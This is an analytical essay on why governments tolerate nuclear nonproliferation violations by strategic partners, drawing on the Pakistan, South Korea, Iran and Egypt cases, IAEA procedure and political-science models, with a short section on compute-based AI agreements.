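# Enforcing nonproliferation agreements against powerful allies and partners

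## Nonproliferation rules and who enforces them

A nonproliferation agreement is a treaty or arrangement in which states promise not to acquire a dangerous technology, or not to help others acquire it. The main ones cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and some researchers and company founders have proposed something similar for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). These promises need an enforcer, a government or body able to penalize a state that breaks them. Enforcement is hard against an enemy and harder against a strategic partner, a state whose cooperation is so valuable that losing it would hurt the enforcer, whether or not the two have an alliance treaty.

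The United States had this problem with Pakistan in the 1980s, when Pakistan was channeling American aid to the Afghans fighting the Soviet army and also trying to build a nuclear bomb. In November 1982, Secretary of State George Shultz warned President Reagan of "overwhelming evidence" that Pakistan's ruler, General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, was breaking his nuclear assurances, according to declassified papers in the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. The next year, the State Department wrote of "unambiguous evidence" of a weapons program, in a document that the nonprofit National Security Archive later published. Military aid continued for seven more years, as the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported.

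*The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) recounts that a U.S. policy review in August 1984 described a "stark choice" between acquiescing in Pakistan's nuclear program and ending the security relationship. The review's drafters thought either outcome would be "a serious foreign policy defeat". Washington had partly meant its aid to buy nuclear restraint, and *Afghan war helped Pakistan keep nuclear option* (Asia News Network) puts that aid at $3.2 billion over six years. Washington got little restraint and kept paying. This is an example of toleration, which means knowing of a violation or a weapons program and choosing not to impose the available penalty.

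### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, so Zia had broken promises to Washington rather than a treaty. Nearly every other state did join, and governments judge most nuclear cases against the NPT.

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), has eleven articles and divides its members into two classes. A "nuclear-weapon State" is one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia (as heir to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China are the five that qualify. Any other country can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built nuclear weapons since then. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined.

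Non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons (Article II) and to accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections that check whether nuclear material has gone to weapons (Article III). The five nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand over weapons or help anyone else get them (Article I). In return for the non-nuclear states' restraint, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and know-how. Article VI also commits all members, including the five, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but sets no deadline. A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests.

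Article IV creates a technical problem because two civilian fuel processes can also produce material for a bomb. One is enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 from less than one percent in natural uranium. Ordinary power stations need fuel enriched to up to about five percent, while a weapon needs roughly 90 percent. The same centrifuges can produce both, and most of the effort goes into the early stages, so partly enriched uranium is much closer to weapons material than the percentages suggest. Before Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran held an estimated 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60 percent. By the inspectors' measure, that is enough for ten weapons if enriched further, according to Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

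The other process is reprocessing, which chemically separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. The plutonium can go back into a reactor or into a bomb. The NPT does not forbid members to enrich or reprocess under safeguards. Carl Robichaud, who funds nuclear-security work, concluded in the magazine Asterisk that a state can therefore meet all its obligations while coming within "a screw's turn" of a weapon.

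The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether states keep their promises. Each non-nuclear treaty member signs a safeguards agreement with the agency and declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the declaration with what they find. The aim is timely detection, which means discovering a violation early enough for a response to change the outcome. The weakness of this system is that inspectors start from the state's own declaration. In the early 1990s, the agency learned that Iraq had a covert weapons program and that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium. It then introduced the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access but is voluntary. About 140 states had the protocol in force as of 2023, according to Robichaud.

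### From inspection to the Security Council

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, its founding charter, inspectors report any noncompliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states. The Board decides by a simple majority of those voting whether noncompliance has occurred. If it has, the Board calls on the state to correct it and reports the case to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. Noncompliance in this sense is a formal finding, distinct from the breach itself, and the diplomats who vote on it follow instructions from their capitals.

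The Board can act against a state without proving that it made, or tried to make, a bomb. *IAEA safeguards* (Carlson, 2022) traces this standard to paragraph 19 of the model safeguards agreement, under which the Board may act if inspectors cannot confirm that all the state's nuclear material has stayed out of weapons. The negotiators chose this wording because they thought proof of diversion would rarely be available. To give the accused state some protection, they required the Board to first allow it every reasonable opportunity to offer reassurance. Carlson also notes that "noncompliance" still has no agreed definition, which leaves the Board considerable discretion. By 2022 the Board had reported six states: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria.

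The NPT has no penalty clause, and the few sanctions in the IAEA Statute are optional. If a state fails to correct a violation within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off technical assistance and call for the return of supplied materials and equipment. On the Board's recommendation, the General Conference of all members may also suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds vote. These measures would probably have little effect on a government that already builds its own centrifuges.

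The Security Council decides on heavier measures, such as binding trade sanctions or the authorisation of force. Any of its five permanent members, which are also the five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers, can veto these measures. A violator with a close ally among the five can therefore expect to escape UN sanctions.

Iran has gone through this process twice. After the IAEA Board reported it to the UN Security Council in 2006, the Council ordered it to halt certain nuclear activities and, when it refused, passed a series of sanctions resolutions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). A 2015 agreement between Iran and six powers suspended those sanctions, but they returned in 2025 after talks on restoring the deal failed.

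The second referral to the Security Council has been slower. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in noncompliance for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. The vote was 19 to 3 with 11 abstentions, according to a Reuters dispatch carried by MyJoyOnline. In the resolution, whose text the UK government (2025) released, the Board recognised that the matter raised questions for the Security Council but did not send the case there. Under the Statute the Board "shall report" noncompliance, but there is no deadline, and in practice the report took another resolution and fifteen months. By then there had been a war, and Iran had shut inspectors out of the bombed sites. In June 2026 the Board, in a resolution of the IAEA (2026), regretted a year of "continued failure" by Iran to remedy its noncompliance. It did not vote to report the case until 9 September 2026, when the vote was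 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions.

Russia and China voted against both the 2025 finding and the 2026 referral, and either can veto new sanctions. The Security Council met on the case in late October, but observers saw the referral as largely symbolic, according to NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access*. In mid-November the agency still could not conclude that Iran's declared material had stayed in peaceful use, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported.

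The conventions on chemical and biological weapons differ mainly in how much outside inspection they allow. The Chemical Weapons Convention has its own inspectorate, and a member that suspects another of violating it can request a "challenge inspection", which can begin within 12 hours of notice and which the accused state may not refuse (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspection or verification process, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons program while a member until defectors exposed it.

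### Detecting, judging and responding

Enforcement involves detection, judgment and response, each handled by different actors. Inspectors, intelligence services and sometimes defectors find out what a state has done. Under the NPT, the IAEA's Board then votes on whether those facts amount to a breach. The power to punish a breach lies with the Security Council, or with individual governments acting alone through sanctions, aid cuts or force. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, points out that the agency inspects and evaluates evidence but does not punish, so enforcement often depends on the preferences of individual states, above all the most powerful ones.

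Detection, judgment and response can each fail while the others work. Detection failed with the Soviet biological program. In Pakistan's case, detection worked very well, as American intelligence followed the purchase of bomb components across several countries. Shultz's memo to Reagan shows that judgment worked too, at least in private, but the response was missing. In Iran's case, as of 2026, there has been a public finding and a referral, but the Council has so far taken no new action.

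Judgment is the hardest job for outsiders to assess. South Korea, a US ally, failed to declare nuclear material and activities, and its case came before the Board in 2004. Egypt's case followed in 2005. Carlson records that the Board considered both breaches very serious but did not find noncompliance in either case. Favouritism towards friendly governments may partly explain this. But Carlson points to poor training, weak regulators and a poor safeguards culture in both countries, and the Board is entitled to accept an innocent explanation if the facts support it. The outcome alone does not show which explanation is right.

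Better inspection is the usual remedy for cheating, but it does not help when an enforcer already knows that a partner is cheating and prefers not to act. It may even make the enforcer's position more awkward. A government that does not want to respond to a violation has a motive to avoid judging whether one occurred, and sometimes to avoid learning the facts. According to the Wilson Center, Reagan's officials feared that if Pakistan answered truthfully about its nuclear program, the administration could not give Congress the certification that the law required for aid to continue.

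### The AI terms

Proposals for an AI agreement borrow heavily from the nuclear nonproliferation system, especially the idea of a choke point. For nuclear weapons, the choke point is highly enriched uranium and plutonium. Robichaud suggested in Asterisk that for AI it is most likely computing power, and Wasil describes proposals to monitor advanced chips much as the IAEA monitors uranium.

Advanced chips are the specialised processors that developers install by the thousand in data centres to build and run the largest AI models. Developers build a model by training it, which means adjusting it to fit a very large body of data. Training compute is the total amount of computation this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. An observer who knows the hardware can estimate it. For example, a developer that runs 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15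 operations a second, at 40 percent of capacity for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) uses roughly 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. If an agreement required states to notify an inspectorate of any training run above 10^25 FLOP, it would cover the run just described. Such a rule is appealing because outsiders might be able to check how much compute a run used, but that amount does not show what the model is for. Robichaud thought large clusters of servers could be located and observed, so detection might be feasible. But he thought it would be hard to tell whether anyone was using them for good or ill, and he saw no consensus on which AI activities were unsafe, so there was no agreed standard for judgment.

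Training a model produces a set of weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without repeating the training. Most developers of the strongest models keep their weights private, while developers of open-weight models publish them for download. Unlike a kilogram of plutonium, which an inspector can weigh and which can be in only one place at a time, weights are a computer file, and a developer cannot recall copies that other people have made.

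## What counts as a violation

People apply the word "violation" to at least five kinds of conduct: breaking a treaty one has joined, building weapons after declining to join, breaking a promise to a supplier, supplying others in breach of one's own commitments, and holding lawful civilian capacity that makes a weapon quicker to build. The last breaks no promise, so a government deciding how to treat a partner first has to ask what the partner promised and to whom.

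### Five kinds of conduct

An NPT member breaks the treaty if it seeks a bomb or hides nuclear material from inspectors. South Korea's safeguards agreement, which the IAEA published, covers "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities" on its territory. A laboratory can therefore put the country in breach with an experiment that has no military purpose. A member can also break the treaty by never signing a safeguards agreement. The NPT allows 18 months to bring one into force. The political scientist Kaplow points out in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions* that Saudi Arabia took about 20 years and that Washington tolerated the delay. As late as 1995, only 55 percent of members had a full agreement in force.

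Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the NPT, so they did not violate it by building nuclear weapons. Kaplow describes all three as IAEA members in good standing. India sat on the IAEA Board in September 2005 and voted to find Iran in breach of its NPT safeguards agreement, according to the IAEA's *Board of Governors Vote Tally* (2005). Other governments can still penalise states outside the NPT through national laws that attach nuclear conditions to aid or exports. One American law, for example, required a certification before Pakistan could receive aid.

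A state outside the treaty can also break a promise to a supplier. Before the NPT, the IAEA generally inspected only particular facilities, usually because the seller had made inspection a condition of sale. A buyer that uses such a facility for weapons work breaks the terms of the deal. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, though India called the test peaceful and so denied breaking its promise. Zia gave Washington similar assurances, but in return for aid. The supplier, rather than an international board, decides whether a breach happened and how to respond, and it may have commercial or strategic reasons to let the breach go.

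The NPT also restricts civilian exports. Members may not send nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear state unless safeguards cover the material. Whether a sale is a violation depends on what the seller has promised. Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, recounts that by late 2005 Iran had given inspectors more than 60 documents about a 1987 offer of centrifuge parts, along with a 15-page description of how to cast and machine enriched uranium metal into hemispheres, a shape used in bombs. Iranians had been in discussions with the network of A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who sold enrichment technology abroad. Khan's sales could have put Pakistan in breach of the NPT if it had been a member, but it was not and had made no promise under the treaty about exports.

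Lawful civilian capacity is the hardest of the five to police. Kaplow lists Japan, South Korea, Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia among the states that have, or are pursuing, civilian nuclear infrastructure they could use for weapons work. In a 1974 memo, Japanese defense officials argued that a latent weapons capability would make the United States more inclined to offer Japan a stronger nuclear guarantee. An ally may dislike such hedging and try to bargain it away, but it cannot call enrichment under safeguards a violation.

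### South Korea's undeclared experiments

On 23 August 2004, South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute had secretly enriched uranium in 2000. They had vaporised uranium metal and used lasers to separate out the uranium-235. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), they started with 3.5 kg of natural uranium and produced about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium. The average enrichment was 10.2 percent, with a peak of 77 percent. These were South Korea's own figures, but they agreed with the inspectors' modelling, and the first samples confirmed the average.

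Earlier, in 1981, researchers at the institute's Seoul site irradiated 2.5 kg of depleted uranium in a research reactor for 82 days. In April and May 1982, they dissolved it to study how to separate the plutonium. The irradiated fuel contained about 0.7 grams of plutonium, and South Korea thought less than 40 milligrams of it ended up in the solution. The IAEA's yardstick for one bomb is 8 kg of plutonium, more than 11,000 times what the fuel contained. South Korea also made about 154 kg of natural uranium metal in the 1980s without reporting it, and used a little of it in the laser experiments.

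The South Korean government said it had neither known of nor authorised these experiments. The Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* supports part of this account. The research institute did not tell the science ministry about the laser enrichment until late June 2004, and seems to have thought it could hide the work because the amount was so small.

But South Korea's disclosure was not entirely voluntary. In November 1997, inspectors found two particles containing plutonium in samples from the Seoul reactor site. The sampling technique was fairly new, and they treated the result with caution. When they raised the matter in December 1999, South Korea did not acknowledge any plutonium work. It admitted the 1982 experiment only on 31 March 2004, after further samples had confirmed the finding. Its records were also wrong. An inventory from May 1982 listed the fuel as still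 in the reactor, and in 1983 South Korea reported it as a discarded assembly that had never been irradiated.

The laser work came out in much the same way. Inspectors asked to visit the laser centre in December 2002 and again in April 2003, and South Korea refused both times. In March 2004 it let them in but barred them from taking samples, and it still maintained that the laser program used no nuclear material. But its Additional Protocol, which had come into force the month before, required a much fuller declaration. South Korea revealed the enrichment when it submitted that declaration in August.

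From then on South Korea cooperated well. It opened its sites, let inspectors interview the scientists and handed over the dismantled equipment for the IAEA to seal, though inspectors had to uncover some of the uranium conversion work themselves. In his report of 11 November 2004, the IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, listed several failures to declare material and facilities between 1982 and 2000. He thought the quantities were not significant but called the nature of the activities and the failure to report them "a matter of serious concern".

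The Board considered the case on 26 November but did not pass a resolution. Its chair issued an agreed conclusion that repeated the "serious concern" but also noted the small quantities and welcomed South Korea's "corrective actions" and "active cooperation" (IAEA, 2004). The Board did not find South Korea in noncompliance or report the case to the Security Council.

### The comparison with Iran

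The Board was also considering Iran's case in the same years. In November 2003, ElBaradei reported that Iran had concealed many nuclear activities and breached its safeguards agreement. The Board found Iran in noncompliance on 24 September 2005, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions. South Korea voted for the finding. In February 2006, the Board voted 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to report the case to the Security Council.

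Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) accused the agency of favouritism. It argued that South Korea, unlike Iran, had enriched uranium to a level that could only reflect an interest in weapons. This puts too much weight on the level reached, 77 percent, which was the peak in a batch weighing a fifth of a gram. Researchers testing how well lasers separate isotopes could reach it without wanting a bomb. The charge of favouritism still deserves an answer, since South Korea was a treaty ally of the United States and Iran was an adversary.

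The bigger difference between the South Korean and Iranian cases was what the experiments were for. Iran was developing centrifuges for an enrichment plant, while South Korea had produced its 200 milligrams and then dismantled the equipment. Duration does not explain the difference, since South Korea's failures stretched over 18 years and inspectors chronicled about 18 years of violations by Iran. The amounts of undeclared material do not explain much either, because one could also call Iran's small. Goldschmidt (2009) notes in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* that Iran used 1.6 kg of uranium gas to test centrifuges and roughly 830 kg of other uranium materials in undeclared experiments.

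Concealment better explains why Iran and South Korea were treated differently, and the IAEA Board's 2005 resolution cited Iran's "history of concealment". South Korea had also concealed things, by refusing visits and keeping false records. But Goldschmidt, who headed the IAEA's safeguards department when both cases arose, saw no sign of military involvement in South Korea and no grounds to conclude that it had a policy of concealment. His judgment depends partly on believing that the scientists had acted without their government's knowledge, which outsiders could not easily check.

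The best evidence that cooperation mattered is Iran's own case. On the day ElBaradei issued his damning 2003 report, Iran told the agency that it would sign the Additional Protocol and suspend enrichment. Goldschmidt gives this as the main reason the Board did not report Iran that month. The Board made its finding only in September 2005, after Iran had resumed uranium conversion, and based it on the breaches in the 2003 report, which it had known about for almost two years. An adversary of Washington had therefore also escaped a finding while it was cooperating.

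Cooperation can explain why South Korea escaped punishment, but it cannot fully explain why the Board avoided a finding of noncompliance. Libya also cooperated when it gave up a secret nuclear weapons program in December 2003 and opened its sites to inspectors. The Board still found it in noncompliance in March 2004, but praised its cooperation and reported it to the Security Council "for information purposes only". The United States then lifted sanctions. The Board could have treated South Korea the same way eight months later.

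Goldschmidt thinks politics "played a dominant role" in that choice, though he does not attribute it only to the American alliance. The Board had not yet found Iran in noncompliance for much more severe violations, so finding against South Korea first would have been awkward. South Korea was also taking part in the six-party talks on North Korea's nuclear program, and other governments did not want to embarrass it. The next year, the Board decided not to report Egypt, another American partner, which had failed to declare 67 kg of imported uranium tetrafluoride and fuel rods enriched to 10 percent, and had run undeclared experiments as late as 2003. Goldschmidt thinks the Board probably took the South Korean precedent into account.

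These four cases cannot show how much being an American partner mattered. The two partners escaped a finding and the two adversaries did not, but Libya had admitted to a weapons program and Iran's work had a plausible military purpose, while inspectors found no military link in South Korea or Egypt. Separating the two explanations would require a case of a partner with a military program or an adversary with minor lapses. South Korea's cooperation and the small scale of its work are good reasons for the lack of a penalty but weaker reasons for the lack of a finding, where politics probably made the difference.

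Goldschmidt proposes that any special report on a single state count as a report of noncompliance unless it states otherwise. The Board could still decide that no penalty was needed. He would have applied this rule retroactively to South Korea and Egypt, with reports to the Security Council for information only. One objection is that the agency's staff might then disclose serious breaches only in their annual report to avoid accusing anyone, although Goldschmidt thinks they would not risk a cover-up. Findlay is more sceptical of fixed rules, arguing that any definition will be hard to apply in ambiguous cases and that the agency needs room for diplomacy. Goldschmidt's rule would at least make it harder to spare a partner quietly, because the Board would have to explain why an admitted failure to declare enrichment was not noncompliance.

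### Past violations and later compliance

Whether an unpunished breach matters depends partly on how other states react. Kaplow starts from the idea that most states give up nuclear weapons on the understanding that others will too. If so, members should be more likely to cheat when they learn that others are cheating, and less likely to when others have a good record of compliance.

To test this, he used data on NPT members from 1968 to 2010, excluding the five recognised nuclear powers. He counted a member as violating the treaty in any year it pursued nuclear weapons, but did not count ordinary safeguards breaches. South Korea's weapons program of the 1970s is therefore a violation, but the experiments it disclosed in 2004 are not. Of the sixteen states with active weapons programs after 1968, nine were NPT members at some point during their programs.

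Kaplow measured the treaty's record as the change in the number of violators over the previous three years. If five members are seeking weapons now and three were seeking them three years ago, the trend is +2. In his basic model, each one-point increase in the trend is associated with roughly double the odds that a member is pursuing weapons (the coefficient is 0.697, and e^0.697 is about 2). The association is about as strong after he controls for factors such as wealth, recent conflict and whether a rival has a nuclear program. For most members the effect is tiny, because they are very unlikely to seek a bomb anyway. But among states already at high risk, the probability of pursuing weapons is about 25 percentage points higher when the record is slightly worsening than when it is slightly improving.

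The record had no significant effect when few members were under full inspection, but its effect was potentially large once at least a quarter were. Kaplow's explanation is that a clean record is reassuring only if inspectors would have caught any cheating.

The association remained when Kaplow counted only violations outside a state's own region, and it was stronger for NPT members than for non-members. One would not expect either result if states were only reacting to dangerous neighbours. The basic count also seems to include the state under study, so a new program in that state would automatically worsen the trend. Counting only other regions removes this effect.

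Kaplow's results call for some caution because the data contain few violators and researchers disagree about when some secret programs began. The basic trend is also the same for every state in a given year, so other worldwide changes, such as the end of the Cold War, could explain some of the result. Kaplow measured how often states sought weapons, not how other governments responded, so his results cannot show whether treating a violator leniently encourages others.

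He nonetheless concludes that Washington might have served its own nonproliferation interests by pressing Saudi Arabia to accept safeguards sooner. He does not code a late safeguards agreement as a violation, so his main result does not directly support this conclusion. A separate finding in the same data supports it better. Members were less likely to seek weapons when a larger share of them had full safeguards in force.

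## Why a government spares its partners

A government that tolerates a partner's weapons program usually reasons that punishing the partner would do more harm than tolerating the program. The partner supplies something vital, such as a base or a supply route, and punishment would put that cooperation at risk. Punishment would also probably fail, because a government that has already taken the risks of building a bomb wants one badly. Harold Brown, President Carter's secretary of defense, took this view of Pakistan, as the historian Hal Brands recalls in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017). Brown said that Washington still objected to Pakistan's nuclear program, but "we will now set that aside for the time being".

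### The argument as an inequality

Let V be the value of the partner's cooperation to the enforcer, and q the probability that punishment would end it. Let H be the harm to the enforcer if the partner gets the weapon, and p the probability that punishment would prevent this. An enforcer that tolerates the program keeps the cooperation and suffers H. An enforcer that punishes expects to lose qV in cooperation and to suffer (1 − p)H from the weapon. Toleration is cheaper when H < qV + (1 − p)H, which simplifies to:

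pH < qV

In words, toleration is cheaper when the harm that punishment would prevent, on average, is smaller than the cooperation it would lose.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the cooperation is worth 100 and the weapon would do 300 worth of harm. Punishment has a 60 percent chance of ending the cooperation and a 10 percent chance of stopping the program. The expected benefit of punishment, pH, is then 30 and the expected loss, qV, is 60, so the enforcer does better to tolerate the program. Punishment would be worthwhile only if its chance of stopping the program were above 20 percent. A government can therefore tolerate a partner's weapons program even if it sincerely believes that the bomb would be a disaster.

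All of these numbers are open to challenge. An enforcer can easily overstate the value of a partner's cooperation, because the partner may have its own reasons to cooperate. Pakistan had Soviet troops across its border in the 1980s and might have kept helping the Afghans even with less American aid. V should include only the cooperation the partner would withdraw in response to enforcement, which is hard to know without trying it.

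The partner also depends on the enforcer, so it may keep cooperating even if it is punished. If the chance of losing the cooperation were 20 percent instead of 60, qV would fall to 20 and punishment would be the better choice. But Dalton (2026), in *"Friendly" Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents*, thinks American leverage of this kind has shrunk. Washington used to coerce allies by threatening to withdraw its protection or impose sanctions. Allies that already doubt that protection have probably factored in its loss.

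Some evidence supports the claim that punishment would fail. In *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), the political scientist Nicholas Miller counted only 3 successes in 22 cases of American sanctions against programs already under way, though he argues that the threat of sanctions deterred other states from starting. But earlier leniency may partly explain a partner's resistance. In a roundtable on Miller's book by Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), Andrew Coe argues that American inducements failed with France and Pakistan because both expected to receive them whether or not they stopped. A partner that expects aid to continue has little reason to give way, and the enforcer may then cite the partner's refusal as a reason to continue the aid.

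The conclusion that toleration does less harm also depends on how far ahead the enforcer looks. Dalton objects that nuclear weapons are probably permanent, while friendships are not. The Soviet Union helped China develop the bomb, but the two countries later fell out and fought on their border in 1969. Pakistan was so valuable to Washington because of the Soviet war in Afghanistan. The Soviet army withdrew in 1989, but Pakistan still has the bomb. It also became a source of nuclear technology for other countries, and some American officials now worry that it is developing long-range missiles to deter the United States.

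Sparing one partner may also encourage other states to break the rules. Let R be the benefit of punishment that comes from discouraging those states, whether or not it stops the partner. Toleration is then the better choice only when pH + R < qV. If R is 40 in the example, the left side rises to 70 while the right side stays at 60, so the enforcer should punish its partner despite a 90 percent chance of failure. The choice therefore depends heavily on how other states would respond to an exception, and scholars disagree about that.

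### Superpower collusion

The enforcer's main rival may respond to an exception by making one for its own friends. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman focus on this possibility in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), using a game-theoretic model, a mathematical description of choices in which each player's best move depends on what the others do.

In Coe and Vaynman's account, each of the two superpowers would like its own friends to have nuclear weapons and the other's friends to go without. But if the United States let its friends arm, the Soviet Union would let its friends arm too. Neither would gain much over the other, and both would lose influence over allies that no longer needed their protection. Both therefore do better if they stop everyone from arming, including their friends. Coe and Vaynman call this collusion because the superpowers reached their understanding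 in private, sometimes disguised it, and cooperated at the expense of certain other states.

The model also combines two older accounts of the NPT, one in which the treaty is a grand bargain that states willingly accepted and another in which it is a cartel that the nuclear powers imposed on everyone else. Coe and Vaynman argue that neither account is sufficient alone. Most states prefer a world where few countries have the bomb to one where many do, so they will comply if they expect others to. But a few states want the bomb whatever others do. If those states got it, others would have less reason to hold back, so the superpowers have to coerce the few who want it regardless.

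Coercion uses up aid, threats and diplomatic favours, so the superpowers can sustain it only if most states comply willingly. If most states wanted weapons regardless, stopping them all would not be worth the resources, and the superpowers would give up. Willing compliance and coercion therefore depend on each other. On this account, if a superpower spares a partner, the partner's neighbours may reconsider their own restraint, and the rival superpower may stop restraining its friends.

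American records show that officials had some of the fears the model assumes. Coe, citing Miller's book, reports that President Kennedy worried that Israel's reactor might lead Egypt to ask the Soviet Union for help developing nuclear weapons. American officials later feared that a South Korean bomb would lead the Soviets or the Chinese to give nuclear weapons to North Korea. The Gilpatric Committee, which President Johnson set up to review nonproliferation policy, recognised that the United States could succeed only with Soviet help.

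Coe and Vaynman also assembled data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the NPT or comply with it, and they report that the reactions support their predictions. One result, as Coe sums it up in the roundtable, is that after the mid-1960s the United States opposed the spread of nuclear weapons to every state, even those it only suspected of interest or capability. But Pakistan's case shows that opposition can require little sacrifice, so evidence that Washington opposed every program does not show that it was willing to give up much to stop each one.

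The historian Leopoldo Nuti, writing in Maddux and Macdonald, accepts that the superpowers colluded but doubts Coe and Vaynman's explanation of why. They think Washington and Moscow changed policy in the 1960s after seeing how difficult France and China became as they acquired their own nuclear weapons. Nuti thinks it mattered more that the Soviet Union became able to strike the United States, which gave both sides a reason to stabilise Europe and, above all, to prevent West Germany from getting nuclear weapons.

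The Soviet Union, like the United States, relaxed its nonproliferation policy for a useful partner, in its case India. Nuti cites research by Balazs Szalontai, who found that a Soviet diplomat at the UN had said the NPT was aimed at West Germany and that a bomb in India or Pakistan "would not cause any serious international tension". Moscow did not criticise India's 1974 nuclear test, partly because a nuclear India might be a useful counterweight to China. This does not refute the collusion model, since staying quiet is different from helping India build a bomb, but it suggests that the superpowers colluded most firmly over states that worried them both.

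The model also assumes two superpowers, and it is unclear which state would take the Soviet Union's role today. Julia Macdonald asks in the same forum whether China would have the same desire to collude, and whether the United States would continue to bear the burden of enforcement alone. Petrovics (2026) argues in *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* that superpower cooperation used to underpin nonproliferation and that great-power competition is now eroding the whole system.

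### Containment and nuclear dominoes

Even if Washington opposed every new nuclear program, it pressed some partners much harder than others. In *Defending Frenemies*, Taliaferro attributes this difference to the Cold War. He compares American policy towards Israel, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan under each president from Kennedy to George H. W. Bush. In his account, every administration ultimately sought to contain Soviet influence in the Middle East and South Asia and to enlist China against the Soviets in East Asia. These goals shaped whether Washington coerced a partner over its nuclear program or accommodated it.

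Pakistan is good evidence for this view because its nuclear ambitions stayed much the same while the strategic situation changed. The United States imposed sanctions on Pakistan in 1977–78 but set aside its objections after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. In the inequality, V rose sharply while H hardly changed, so fear of proliferation alone cannot explain the reversal. Containment could also make Washington stricter. Because it was courting China, it had an extra reason to stop Taiwan from building a bomb.

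In the 1950s and early 1960s, American officials seriously considered letting certain allies have nuclear weapons. Miller thinks that the first Chinese test, in 1964, and the Indian test of 1974 led Washington to oppose proliferation in general. The tests strengthened officials' fear of nuclear dominoes, meaning that one country's bomb would make others more likely to seek one. The tests also drew more of the government's attention to the problem and gave supporters of stricter rules a political opening. If the domino effect is large, a government that makes exceptions for its friends will soon lose control of who gets the bomb. Miller found that after 1964 Washington opposed the programs of all nine allied or non-aligned states that pursued nuclear weapons, and that officials constantly worried about dominoes.

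His reviewers question the timing and size of the effect. Matthew Fuhrmann points out that even before China's nuclear test in 1964, officials feared that one country's nuclear weapons would lead others to build their own. A CIA memorandum of 1957 called it "almost certain" that West Germany would follow if France built nuclear weapons on its own, yet Washington did not adopt a strict policy then. Fuhrmann also notes that President Nixon was fairly relaxed about proliferation between 1969 and 1973, only a few years after China's test.

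Coe argues that the domino effect cannot have been very large, since the United States stopped most other states from getting the bomb even after the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel and India had it. He suggests that the Chinese and Indian tests may have changed American policy by exposing gaps in it. China's test showed that a country with little industry could build a bomb, and India's showed that civilian nuclear exports could contribute to one. Much of the American response dealt with those gaps. After India's test, for example, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict sales of sensitive nuclear technology.

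Coe's point about the size of the effect weakens Miller's history less than it seems to, because officials can act on an exaggerated fear. Kaplow's finding that cheating is more common when the record of compliance is worsening also gives the fear some basis. But fear that proliferation will spread cannot easily explain why Washington eased its pressure on Pakistan, since a Pakistani bomb could also encourage other countries to seek one. Miller better explains why Washington had a general rule, and Taliaferro better explains when it made exceptions.

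### Which violators get punished

In *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations*, Kaplow thinks enforcers judge a violator's intentions by its record of joining nonproliferation agreements. This explanation does not rely on friendship between the enforcer and the violator.

Whether a state joins a single treaty shows little about how strong it wants the rules to be, so it helps to compare its choices across several treaties with different demands. Kaplow imagines three countries that want weak, moderate and strong rules. All three will join a weak treaty, but only the third will join a strong one, so an observer can rank them by which treaties they have joined. IAEA safeguards allow this kind of ranking, since a state can choose among seven arrangements, from no agreement to full safeguards with an Additional Protocol.

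Kaplow measured these preferences with a statistical method that political scientists use to place legislators on a left-right scale based on their votes. He treated each agreement as a vote and gave every state a nonproliferation score. Among states that sought nuclear weapons, those with stronger scores were less likely to face economic sanctions or attacks on their nuclear facilities.

According to Kaplow, enforcers may see less need to punish a state with a good record because they think it will respond to diplomacy or rewards. They may also think its bomb would be less dangerous, because the state seems less likely to share the technology or challenge the international order. The finding contradicts the common expectation that governments will punish a state more harshly for breaking a treaty than for doing the same thing without having joined.

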